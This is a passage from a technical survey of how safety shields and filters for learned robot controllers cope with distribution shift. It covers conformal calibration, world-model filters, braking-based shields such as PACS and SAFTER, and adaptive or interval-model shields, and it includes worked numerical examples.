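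Conformal prediction sets the limit c so that, on new runs that resemble the training data, most transitions stay below c with a chosen probability. This calibrates only the rate of false alarms. Seo and colleagues have no labelled examples of truly unfamiliar transitions, so the calibration doesn't measure how many of those rise above c. They therefore claim a statistical assurance only for the detector, not for the whole filter.

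The networks can also agree when they are wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch to a simulated road. The car moved 1.5 times as fast on the patch as it had in training. The disagreement between UNISafe's networks hardly changed, and the car crashed. All the networks had learned from the same normal road, so they made the same mistake.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image. Their filter draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius that depends on recent prediction errors, and uses the lowest value of V inside it. On the slippery patch, the errors rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time. In another test, a real robot arm tipped a tomato into a bin while the filter received images ten steps old. The new filter rescued twice as many failing runs as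 the best earlier filter.

Their theorem limits how often the prediction error can exceed the radius. It does not show that V is correct inside the ball, and it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal claim no formal safety guarantee. Their filter also has to observe an error before it can react. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead trains the filter in advance against disturbances to the world model's predictions.

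### When an override confuses the policy

In Cao and Bansal's simulations, the arm left its task unfinished more often when the world model was inaccurate. The safety policy moved the arm away from danger, but the task policy had not been trained to continue from there. Any shield can cause this problem for a policy trained by imitation, because the demonstrations show people doing the task but not recovering from an override. An override can therefore put the policy in a situation missing from its training data, where its next actions may be worse and lead to more overrides.

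The filter in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) searches for a smaller correction instead of switching abruptly to a safety policy. It can compare thousands of candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds.

The path-consistent safety filter (PACS) in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) keeps the robot on the path that the policy has chosen and changes only its speed. A diffusion policy outputs several actions at once, and PACS first turns them into one smooth trajectory. Up to 1,000 times a second, it then checks a short stretch of that trajectory followed by a braking manoeuvre along the same path. It calculates every position that the robot and nearby people could reach in that time. If a harmful collision is impossible, the robot continues. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.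 The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing or stopping the robot does not produce unfamiliar inputs.

The safety proof uses the usual induction, since the robot always has a verified way to stop. It requires limits on how fast people can move, on the errors in measuring their positions, and on how far the robot strays from its planned motion. The policy may work from images alone, but the filter needs measured positions, so the proof applies to collisions with people but not to spills.

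Römer and colleagues tested PACS on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a person's hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Across four combinations of task and policy, with 30 runs each, the average success rate was 79% without PACS and 80% with it. The robot broke the safety limits in 56% of time steps without PACS and in none with it.

In the sorting task, the policy succeeded in 80% of runs with PACS but only 43% with a filter based on control barrier functions, which pushed the arm aside when a person came near. Recordings of the arm's path show that the barrier filter often pushed it into areas the demonstrations didn't cover, and that the policy struggled to return.

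The gap was even larger in three simulated tasks, where average success was 4% with the barrier filter and 72% with PACS, though the unsafe standard controller reached 91%. Most of the drop from 91% to 72% seems to come from converting the policy's actions into joint movements, because success was only 70% when PACS made the conversion and never braked. Braking also cannot get the robot past a stationary obstacle, and Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such obstacles to future work.

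### A learned ranking with a separate shield

A learned model can still be useful if safety does not depend on it. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a world model to choose among actions and a conventional shield to determine which actions are allowed.

At each decision, the system generates up to 16 candidate action sequences. The world model predicts how much progress each would make and how likely it is to cause a collision, leave the robot stuck or fail, and combines these predictions into a score. The shield then applies eight fixed checks, including whether the robot's body would hit anything on the way, whether it would stay balanced, and whether it could still brake in time afterwards. The robot carries out the beginning of the best-scoring sequence that passes. If none passes, it stops. If stopping is not enough, it tries backing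 up to an earlier state, then generating new candidates, then calling a person.

Zhong and colleagues prove that every sequence the system selects passes the shield's checks, however inaccurate the world model is, because the system never considers a sequence that fails them. Physical safety also requires that the shield's model of the robot be conservative and its map of free space be correct. The researchers calibrate the collision predictions so that a predicted risk of 70%, for example, means a collision about 70% of the time. Even so, the predictor missed 14% of collisions in testing, which is a good reason not to use it as the shield.

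They compared the parts of the system in 600 simulated runs each.

| System | Task success | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% |
| Ranking and shield | 62% | 3% |

The shield accounts for most of the reduction in collisions, and the ranking accounts for most of the gain in success. The full system's lead over the shield alone is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.014), but its 3-point lead in success over the ranking alone could well be due to chance (p ≈ 0.29).

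Separating the shield from the learned ranking also suits a robot's computer, because the shield takes 14 milliseconds and can check actions without waiting for a full ranking, which takes about 590. But all eight of the shield's checks concern the robot's own motion and the space around it. If the robot were carrying an open bag of sweets, only the ranking could account for a spill, and the ranking has no guarantee.

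## How changed conditions break a shield's guarantee

A shield's proof assumes that the robot moves as the model predicts, that its surroundings behave as the model allows, that its sensors are accurate enough, and that the specification still describes what is dangerous. Distribution shift breaks the guarantee when it makes one of these assumptions false. A shift that affects only the policy does not make any of them false.

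| What changes | Example | Effect on the shield |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's dynamics | A wet floor or a heavier load | It miscalculates where the robot will end up |
| The surroundings | A new glass door, or a person who runs | It treats occupied space as free |
| The sensors | Mud on the camera | It checks actions for the wrong state |
| What counts as dangerous | A smaller tank on the same pump | It enforces an outdated rule |
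| Only the policy's performance | Wallpaper unlike any in the training images | It has more bad proposals to override |

Some probabilistic shields also keep their guarantee when only the policy changes, including *RECREG* and the risk-budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues.

The robot may still do its job badly. Suppose 1% of the policy's proposals were unsafe in testing but 20% are unsafe in a new building. The shield now replaces a fifth of the actions, and if it always brakes instead, the robot may hardly move.

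Other shields are more sensitive to changes in the policy. If a shield only compares each action's risk with a threshold, crashes can become more frequent when the policy starts taking the maximum permitted risk at every step. A filter calibrated on one policy's actions may also exceed its stated error rate when a different policy controls the robot.

### When the environment leaves the abstraction

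In the game used to build a logic-based shield, Alshiekh and colleagues count any event outside the abstraction as a win for the robot, so their proof guarantees nothing after such an event. The guarantee does not return when the disturbance ends, because the game stays in the "paradise" state. A shield that follows the construction exactly keeps permitting every action, even if the disturbance lasted only one second, unless an engineer adds a way to reset it. There may also be no warning before an accident. If a drone's model contains no north wind, the first observation that contradicts the model could be the drone hitting a building.

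*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of such a change on a simulated robot. The robot had to cross a grid of 100 squares, 16 of them holes. A small neural network predicted how far each action would move the robot, and the shield blocked any action predicted to end in a hole.

For the first 350 episodes, each action moved the robot one square, and the shielded robot never fell into a hole, even while it was learning. The researchers then made the floor slippery, so each action moved the robot two squares. The shield kept checking the next square, but the robot slid into the one beyond it and soon started falling into holes. The falls stopped being a problem only after the network had retrained on samples of the new movements, collected 1,000 at a time.

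Over all 50 trials, the robot reached unsafe states about 50 times less often with the shield than without it. But this average includes long periods when the shield's model was correct, and the failures came just after the change. A real robot might not survive long enough to collect the new data.

### Less grip than the model assumes

In the earlier wet-floor example, the robot travels at 2 m/s and its shield reserves 0.5 metres for braking at 4 m/s², ignoring the delay before the brakes respond. If the floor has only enough grip for braking at 2 m/s², the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s. The shield may detect within a fraction of a second that the robot is slowing too gradually, but the robot is already braking as hard as it can, so it can avoid the obstacle only by steering away.

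For any initial speed v, the impact speed is

```
v × √(1 − actual deceleration / assumed deceleration)
```

If the robot has 10% less grip than the model assumes, it hits the obstacle at 32% of its original speed, or about 0.6 m/s in this example. Even with 1% less grip, it hits at 10% of its original speed.

A shield built for the lower grip would reserve 1 metre. The robot would be safe on both floors, but on the dry one it would stop half a metre earlier than necessary. If the robot had to work within 0.5 metres of obstacles, the shield would have to limit its speed to 1.4 m/s everywhere. Allowing for ice as well would make the robot even slower.

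A heavier load has the same effect if the brakes are the limiting factor, because the same braking force produces half the deceleration when the total mass doubles. If the tyres slide first, the deceleration hardly changes, because the extra weight also presses them harder against the floor. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) lists friction, mass distribution and the softness of the ground among the properties that can change between runs without the robot observing them.

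### New surroundings, worse sensors and outdated rules

A braking distance can also become too short when people move faster than the shield assumes. The robot in the example takes half a second to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the shield has to start braking when the two are 1.3 metres apart. If the person runs at 4 m/s, it has to start at 2.5 metres. A shield designed only for walkers brakes too late for a runner, even with a perfect model of the robot.

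Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues similarly criticize Thumm and Althoff's earlier shield for robot arms. It prevented every collision with a person in its tests, but the tests covered only a limited range of human movements.

When the sensors change, the shield may correctly calculate what is safe in a state that the robot is not in. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) allows for imperfect sensing by estimating a range of possible perception errors from data. (A POMDP is an MDP in which the robot receives observations instead of the true state.) With probability at least λ, the range contains the true error rates. If it does, the robot stays safe for H steps with probability at least

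```
(βγ)^H
```

Here β is the minimum probability that an action accepted by the shield is admissible, and γ is the minimum probability that an admissible action keeps the robot safe for one more step. If both are 0.99, the bound is 67% for 20 steps and 13% for 100. The paper notes that a robot may be much safer in practice than this bound suggests. But λ accounts only for chance in whether the collected data set is representative, and doesn't cover the case where mud on the lens later pushes the error rates outside the estimated range.

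A rule can become outdated without making the proof false. Suppose someone moves the shield for the 100-litre water tank to an 80-litre tank. The shield still lets the policy open the valve at any level up to 93 litres, so the new tank can overflow. The level then stays at 80 litres while the valve is open, which the model allows because water may be flowing out as fast as it flows in. The robot still obeys the rule because the level never reaches 100 litres. Monitoring the model cannot detect this mistake because no observation contradicts the model, so someone has to compare the rule with the new tank.

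### Small errors in the probabilities

Probabilistic shields can fail more gradually when the model includes every possible event but some of its probabilities are slightly wrong. Suppose that for every state and action, the total variation distance between the real and modelled distributions over next states is at most η, meaning that the probabilities of any event differ by at most η. Then the real probability of failure within h steps exceeds the modelled one by at most hη.

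To derive this, fix a policy. Let R(s, h) be the real probability of failing within h steps from state s, and M(s, h) the modelled one. P(s, s′) and Q(s, s′) are the real and modelled probabilities of moving from s to s′ under that policy. If s is not already a failure, then

```
R(s, h) − M(s, h) = Σ P(s, s′) · [R(s′, h − 1) − M(s′, h − 1)]
                  + Σ [P(s, s′) − Q(s, s′)] · M(s′, h − 1)
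```

The top line is an average of the errors for h − 1 steps, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The bottom line is at most η, because M is always between 0 and 1. Each step therefore adds at most η to the error. The error is zero when no steps remain, so with h steps remaining it is at most hη.

The drone demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* used a horizon of 20 steps and, in one version, a threshold of 0.03. If η is 0.005, an action that just meets this threshold could have a real risk of 0.03 + 20 × 0.005 = 0.13, more than four times the threshold. The wind in the demonstration displaced the drone in 5% of steps, and a real rate of just 5.5% would produce an η of 0.005.

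If the wind displaced the drone twice as often as modelled, η would be 0.05 and the bound would allow the risk to rise by 1, so it would not limit the risk. The bound is this loose because it assumes every extra gust causes a crash. If gusts could cause a crash on only two of the 20 moves, the same argument would limit the increase to 0.1.

Several papers work backward from the result to find how accurate a model must be. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls it "error amplification". *RECREG* requires η to be at most the tolerated extra risk divided by the horizon, so keeping the extra risk within 0.01 over 20 steps requires an η of 0.0005 or less. The number of observations that *RECREG* needs for each state and action grows with the square of the horizon divided by the tolerated risk, so doubling the horizon requires about four times as much data.

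Experiments in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggest that this is a practical problem. With small or moderate amounts of data, shields built from the single most likely value of each probability often let the robot fail more than the specification allowed. Shields that allowed for a range of values met the specification, although with very little data the ranges were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist.

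Those ranges cover errors from having too few samples. If the wind changes after the researchers have collected their data, the true probabilities may lie outside the ranges, and the theorem no longer applies. Data alone also cannot prove that an event is impossible, so the method needs to know in advance which transitions can occur, or the smallest probability that any of them can have.

### Thresholds calibrated on past errors

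Some shields measure how wrong their predictions have been and add a safety margin based on the result. Conformal prediction is a way to choose this margin. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the standard recipe. Sort n past errors from smallest to largest and, for a coverage of 1 − α, choose the error whose position in the list is

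```
(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up
```

Suppose a robot predicts where a person will be in one second, and an engineer has recorded 99 of its prediction errors. For 90% coverage, the margin is the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 0.3 metres, the shield adds at least 0.3 metres to the distance it keeps between the robot and the predicted position. Kwon and colleagues use a conformal margin in much the same way to reject unsafe actions.

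The method works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it is no larger than the margin (ignoring ties). This holds even if the prediction model is poor, although a poor model makes the margin wide. High coverage requires a lot of data, because the chosen position must fall within the list. For 99.9% coverage, the engineer needs at least 999 errors.

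The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this condition. If people start moving more erratically, the new error is more likely to be near the top of the ranking. Suppose the original errors were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and all errors then double. The old margin will cover only about 45% of the new ones.

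Exchangeability can also fail without any change in conditions, since successive errors in one run tend to be similar. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) show that the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction on Australian electricity-use data fell far below its 90% target for a long period.

### Weighted and adaptive versions

If engineers know how the mix of situations has changed, they can give more weight to the most relevant past errors. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced this method. Suppose half the calibration errors came from carpet and half from tiles, but the robot now spends 95% of its time on tiles. Each tile error gets a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and each carpet error a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Engineers then compute the margin from the weighted errors, which restores the coverage guarantee.

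This requires accurate weights and an unchanged distribution of errors on each surface. It would not help if the tiles became wet, because the errors recorded on dry tiles would no longer be representative. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses such weights when inferring temporal-logic rules from trajectories, and calls the resulting thresholds approximate.

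Barber and colleagues instead limit the damage from a change of unknown form. In their method, each past error i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed without looking at the data. If the errors are independent and εᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of error i and that of the new error, the loss of coverage is at most

```
2 × Σ wᵢεᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)
```

Suppose 79 of the 99 errors come from a dry floor and the latest 20 from a wet one, where the robot is now working, and the distance between the two distributions is 0.3. If all the errors have equal weight, coverage could drop by as much as 2 × 79 × 0.3/100, or 47 percentage points, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 43%. If the engineer knows when the floor became wet and gives the dry-floor errors no weight, the guarantee returns to 90%. The margin is then the 19th smallest of only 20 errors, so the actual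 coverage depends more on chance. In practice, nobody knows the distances exactly, and engineers often reduce the weight of errors at a fixed rate as they age.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the margin after every prediction and need no assumption about how conditions change. Their rule is

```
αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)
```

where α is the target error rate, αₜ is the rate used to set the current margin, and errₜ is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. With a target of 0.1 and their step size of 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.0005.

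Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses approaches the target in the long run. With these settings, the share after T predictions differs from the 10% target by at most 181/T. The bound therefore allows up to 281 misses in the first 1,000 predictions, which a robot making ten predictions a second would complete in less than two minutes. After 10,000 predictions, the share of misses can be at most 11.8%.

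In tests on stock-market data, the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to its 90% target even during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed threshold failed for shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae. But Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. A long-run average is much less useful for a robot, because extra caution later does not undo an earlier collision. The average can also meet the target because the margin is sometimes far too wide. If αₜ falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite, and a shield that relied on it would have to stop the robot.

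## Shields designed for changed conditions

An engineer who expects conditions to change can build a shield that covers a range of conditions in advance, or one that updates its model while the robot works. A fixed shield does not have to detect changes within its range, but it always restricts the robot as if the worst condition in that range held. An updating shield can allow more actions, but it needs data from the new conditions before it can react, and the robot has to stay safe until then.

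### Ranges instead of single probabilities

An interval model replaces each transition probability of an MDP with a lower and an upper limit. A probabilistic shield then calculates the smallest achievable risk as before, but assumes the least favourable probabilities within the limits:

```
x(s, h) = min over a of  max over P of  Σ P(s′) · x(s′, h − 1)
```

The inner maximum is easy to find. The program gives every next state its lowest allowed probability, then adds the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits.

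In the earlier drone example, flying north from cell 4A led to a collision 5% of the time and otherwise to a cell with a remaining risk of 0.02, for a total risk of 0.069. Suppose the 5% comes from 2,050 recorded moves. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts the true probability between 2% and 8% with 95% confidence. The worst case is then 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0.02, or about 0.098, so a shield with a threshold of 0.07 now blocks the move. If the model contains 1,000 such probabilities and all the intervals must hold at once, the same precision requires about 5,900 observations for each.

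The calculation finds the worst-case probabilities separately at each step, so its guarantee also covers wind that changes during a flight, as long as each probability stays within its limits.

The remaining assumption is that the limits are wide enough. An engineer can record flights in both calm and stormy weather and combine the limits, but this makes the shield stricter on every flight. If storms raise the collision probability to between 10% and 14%, the combined range is 2% to 14%, and the shield calculates the risk of flying north as 0.157 even on a calm day.

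If the wind moves outside the limits, the shield does not react. A separate monitor that compares collisions with the limits would take too long to detect the change. With a true collision probability of 14% and an upper limit of 8%, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 416 moves to establish the difference, and the drone would hit the building about 58 times in those moves. A sharper test would need fewer moves but would still rely on collisions as evidence, so measuring gusts in open air is much safer.

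### Recovery with an uncertain model

Recovery-based shields apply a similar idea to continuous motion. They test a backup controller, as model predictive shielding does, but on a learned model of the robot's motion. The model is often a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction an error margin that is narrow near past data and wide elsewhere. The shield accepts an action only if every predicted path within these margins stays safe. Wider margins in unfamiliar states therefore make the backup controller take over sooner.

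This protects the robot in states it has not visited, but not when conditions change in familiar states. If all the data come from a dry corridor, the margin there stays narrow after someone mops the floor. The margin also depends on how smoothly the engineer assumes the dynamics vary. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) criticise methods based on Gaussian processes for lacking end-to-end guarantees under assumptions that are easy to validate.

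### SAFTER on unfamiliar maps

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) also checks for recovery, but it uses a fixed braking model and takes the obstacles from a live laser scan. Cinun and Hu trained a policy to steer a simulated Unitree Go2 and later tried it on a real one. The policy proposes a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate ten times a second. A separate, fixed controller moves the legs.

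The filter predicts the robot's path if its commanded speeds decayed to zero. It compares 120 laser readings with the robot's predicted position at 20 moments over the next four seconds, which makes 2,400 clearance checks. It then combines these with conditions on the robot's current motion, its stopping place and the command limits, using a smooth version of the minimum:

```
softmin(c₁, …, cₙ) = −(1/κ) · log(e^(−κc₁) + … + e^(−κcₙ))
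```

The result is never larger than the smallest of the values c₁ to cₙ, so if it is at least zero, every condition holds. The filter uses this number as a control barrier function, which leaves only one constraint. A short formula gives the smallest correction that satisfies it. The calculation takes 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 milliseconds when a solver handles every condition separately.

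Cinun and Hu kept the filter on during training. The learning algorithm also calculated how a change in the proposed command would change the filtered one, so the policy could learn from the corrections. The five training maps contained round obstacles of one size. The researchers tested the policies on three new maps. The low-shift map had more obstacles, with the start and goal reversed. The medium-shift map had narrower passages, and the high-shift map had obstacles of different sizes, a square obstacle and even tighter gaps. The table shows the share of 500 runs on each map in which the robot reached its goal.

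| Method | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter in training or testing | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% |
| Filter without a recovery check | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| Same recovery check, using a solver | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% |
| SAFTER, no training penalty for corrections | 95.6% | 94.4% | 76.2% |
| SAFTER, policy not trained through the correction formula | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% |

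The recovery check helped at every size of shift. The short formula was faster than the solver but had no other consistent advantage. Penalising corrections during training reduced success on the two harder maps.

Cinun and Hu tested SAFTER with its filter off only on the training maps, where success fell from 99.7% to 95.1%. The unfiltered policy in the table is a different policy that was trained without a filter. It is therefore unclear how much of SAFTER's success on new maps came from the filter and how much from the policy trained with it.

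None of the SAFTER runs in the table's third row timed out, so every unsuccessful run ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall. On the high-shift map this happened in 38.6% of runs, with the filter on throughout. The last row used the same filter, but the failure rate was 93.8%. A shield's guarantee should not depend on the policy, so either the theorem's assumptions did not hold in many of these runs, or the robot fell over, which the filter does not check for.

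Cinun and Hu prove safety for a simplified model in which the filter acts continuously. The real program checks the predicted path only every 0.2 seconds and updates its correction every 0.1 seconds. The proof also assumes that the legs carry out the commands accurately and that the obstacles are stationary and visible.

The braking model also overestimates how quickly the robot can stop. It assumes the commanded speed decays at a rate of 8 per second, so a robot moving at 2 m/s travels only 0.25 metres further. To follow that command exactly, the robot would have to start braking at 16 m/s², more than its feet could normally manage without slipping. A fixed margin of about 0.84 metres in front of the robot makes up for this on a floor with good grip. If the floor allowed a deceleration of only 1 m/s², the robot would need 2 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle. The tests varied the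 map layout but not the friction.

The filter responds to a new layout with little delay because each scan measures the obstacles again. However, it can't account for an obstacle hidden behind another until the hidden one comes into view, which may be too late. A slippery floor is harder to detect because the filter uses the last command instead of the measured speed. A slide therefore affects its calculation only when the next scan shows the obstacle closer than expected.

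On the real robot, SAFTER succeeded in 22 of 30 trials on one map, where the best competing method succeeded in 19. On another map, SAFTER succeeded in 23 of 30 trials and the best competing method in 5. The first difference could easily be due to chance, but the second is too large for that.

### Inferring friction from recent movements

Kwon and colleagues developed Adaptive Shielding, a method that updates its model of the robot's motion while the robot runs. To measure the effect of changes in hidden parameters, they first trained six existing safe-learning algorithms on a simulated robot, once with fixed physics and once with gravity, mass, friction and similar properties changing between episodes. The total safety cost during training rose from 18.0 with fixed physics to 38.4 with changing physics, even though the algorithms received the new values as inputs.

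Adaptive Shielding does not need those values. Before deployment, the researchers train several neural networks g₁ to gₖ on movements recorded under many different conditions. The prediction for the next state is a weighted sum of their outputs:

```
predicted next state = b₁ · g₁(s, a) + … + bₖ · gₖ(s, a)
```

The networks stay fixed during deployment, and only the weights b₁ to bₖ change. The program uses least squares to find the weights that best fit the robot's recent movements, which takes little computation because there are only a few weights. The weights indirectly describe current conditions such as friction and mass, and the policy also receives them as inputs.

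At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. If the robot is far enough from every obstacle, it carries out the policy's action without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the policy generates several candidate actions.
3. The model predicts the robot's next position and those of the obstacles for each candidate.
4. The shield accepts a candidate if the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle is more than d + 2Γ. Here d is the required distance, and Γ is an error margin from adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the margin after misses.
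5. The robot carries out one of the accepted candidates with the largest predicted distances. If the shield accepts none, the robot uses the candidate with the largest predicted distance anyway.

The margin counts twice because the robot and the obstacle could each be closer to the other than predicted. If d is 0.3 metres and Γ is 0.05 metres, the predicted distance must exceed 0.4 metres. If the floor becomes slippery and the predictions get worse, Γ grows and the shield keeps the robot further from the obstacle.

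### What the theorem limits

Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on the long-run share of unsafe steps. Let δ be the chosen rate of prediction errors larger than Γ, and let ε be the chance that no action passes the test at a given step. If an action passes and the error is within the margin, the next state is safe. The chance of an unsafe step is therefore at most δ(1 − ε) + ε, and averaging over time gives

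```
long-run share of unsafe steps ≤ δ + ε̄(1 − δ)
```

where ε̄ is the long-run average of ε. The proof treats δ as the chance of a miss at each step, whereas adaptive conformal prediction controls only the average number of misses. This matters little here. Every unsafe step involves a miss or the lack of a safe action, so simply adding the two averages gives almost the same limit, δ + ε̄.

The researchers set δ to 2%. If a safe action is always available, the theorem allows 20 unsafe steps per 1,000. If no safe action is available at 5% of steps, it allows 69. A robot could break the safety rule in practically every run and still stay within these limits.

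The theorem also puts no limit on ε̄, and when ε̄ is 1, the guarantee holds even if the robot is always unsafe. The shield predicts only one step ahead, so it can accept an action that leaves the robot moving too fast and too close to a wall for any later action to prevent a collision. Kwon and colleagues try to make such situations rare by training the policy to avoid long-term risk.

To create unfamiliar test conditions, the researchers multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by factors of 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5. In most tasks they also added two hazards. Their plots show that the shield combined with the risk-averse training balanced reward and safety better than the rival algorithms did, and better than either part alone.

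The benefit seems to depend heavily on the task, based on results from the end of training under familiar conditions. When a simulated robot had to drive in circles, the share of unsafe steps fell from 13.4% with a standard algorithm to between 2.0% and 4.3% with the shield and risk-averse training. In a button-pressing task, another standard algorithm had 1.7% unsafe steps. Adding the shield and risk-averse training gave between 1.6% and 2.4%, depending on the number of candidate actions, so some versions were less safe than the standard algorithm. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to large prediction errors, which can make the ranking of actions unreliable.

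The method assumes that some weighted sum of the trained networks can describe the new conditions. If the networks were trained only on data from robots with four working wheels, there may be no good weights for a robot with a punctured tyre. The method also assumes that the robot can measure where the obstacles are and that the hidden parameters stay constant during each episode.

The shield is weakest just after a change. It does not apply the conformal margin during the first 100 steps of each episode, while it collects prediction errors. At ten steps a second, this would take ten seconds. A robot on a newly wet floor would therefore have the least protection when its model was least accurate. The theorem's guarantee still holds because it concerns an average over an endless run, which a finite number of steps does not affect.

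### Proving safety for a whole family of models

Feng and colleagues start with wide limits on a model's unknown parameters and narrow them as data arrive. An expert writes the model and proves once, before deployment, that the controller is safe for every parameter value within the current limits. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. At runtime, the shield only has to update the limits and evaluate a formula.

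In one example, a train has to stop before a given point. Its real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If the strongest braking command is −B, the shield can rely on a deceleration of

```
(lower limit on θ) × B − (upper limit on φ)
```

Suppose the wall robot from earlier sections has B = 4 m/s². If θ could be as low as 0.5 and φ as high as 0.2, the guaranteed deceleration is 1.8 m/s², and the robot needs 1.11 metres to stop from 2 m/s, again ignoring the delay. If measurements then show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.1, the deceleration is at least 3.5 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 0.57 metres.

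Besides the usual induction, the expert has to prove that a safe state stays safe when the limits narrow. Otherwise, learning more about the brakes could make the robot's current state unsafe.

The limits come from noisy measurements, so each has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose a sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and an upper limit is allowed a one-in-100-million chance of being too low. The limit then has to be 2.8 m/s² above a single measurement, but only 0.28 m/s² above the average of 100 independent measurements.

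Averaging is less useful if the unknown varies from place to place. In a second train example, the slope of the track changes the acceleration by f(x), where x is the train's position. The expert knows only that f changes by at most k per metre, so a measurement taken at xᵢ needs an extra margin of k|x − xᵢ| when used to estimate f(x). Averaging more measurements reduces the noise but includes older ones from further back, where the slope may have been different.

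Feng and colleagues let a learned policy decide which measurements to combine and when. To prevent it from selecting only favourable ones, they hide the measured values from it and let it use each measurement only once. Each update to the limits also uses up part of a safety budget, the total chance of error that the engineer will accept. When the budget runs out, the limits stay as they are and the robot can continue safely with them.

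The resulting theorem guarantees that, for a safety budget of ε, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, however long it lasts. This is stronger than a limit on average cost. In the experiments, ε was one in 1,000 for a train that learned on a single track and one in ten million per episode for the other tasks.

| Task | Reward without a shield | Crashes in training without a shield | Reward with fixed limits | Reward with updated limits |
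|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither shield allowed any crashes during or after training. Updating the limits recovered more than half of the reward lost to the fixed shield on the single track, and nearly all of it in the aircraft task. The unknown in the aircraft task was whether the other pilot was following the standard avoidance rules, so the shield had to guard against hostile behaviour until observations ruled it out. All these simulations matched the expert's models, so the absence of crashes confirms that the method works as proved but does not test what happens when a model is wrong.

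### A change in the middle of a run

Feng and colleagues require the real environment to belong to the expert's family of models. The form of the equations, the distribution of the sensor noise and limits such as k must all be correct. Within that family, the robot is safe before it takes any measurements, because the initial limits cover every possibility. This is the main advantage over Adaptive Shielding, which has to collect data before its margin takes effect.

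The advantage disappears if a quantity the model treats as constant changes during the run. The program replaces a limit only when it finds a tighter one, so it cannot correct a limit that has become too tight. Suppose the wall robot has established that it can decelerate by at least 3.5 m/s², and then its brakes overheat and deliver only 1.8 m/s². The shield still reserves only 0.57 metres for stopping from 2 m/s, so the robot hits the wall, as it did on the wet floor.

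An engineer could make the shield return to its original limits whenever a measurement contradicts the tighter ones. This would help only if the robot still had enough room. A robot moving at 2 m/s, 0.6 metres from the wall, is safe under the tighter limits but already too close under the original ones, which require 1.11 metres.

The varying-slope example suggests a better way to handle gradual changes. As the train moves away from its last measurement, the shield widens the range of slope effects it allows for, at the fastest rate the model permits. An engineer could treat brake wear the same way, widening the range over time, if the fastest possible rate of wear were known. A sudden brake failure has no such rate, so the shield would need a fixed safety margin for it from the start.

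### Repairing a false assumption

A program can adapt a logic-based shield by changing the shield's assumptions about the environment. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* uses rules that require certain behaviour from the robot as long as the environment satisfies these assumptions. When an observation contradicts an assumption, the program looks for a weaker one that fits the observations, using a technique that learns logical rules from examples. It then computes a new shield, and weakens the robot's goals only if it has to.

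In the original model of the 100-litre water tank, the level rises by at most 2 litres a second with the valve open, and the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. If the water pressure increases and the level rises by 3 litres in one second, the original guarantee no longer holds. A repaired model allows a rise of 3 litres a second. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, so the level can rise by 9 litres in that time, and the new shield forbids opening the valve above 90 litres.

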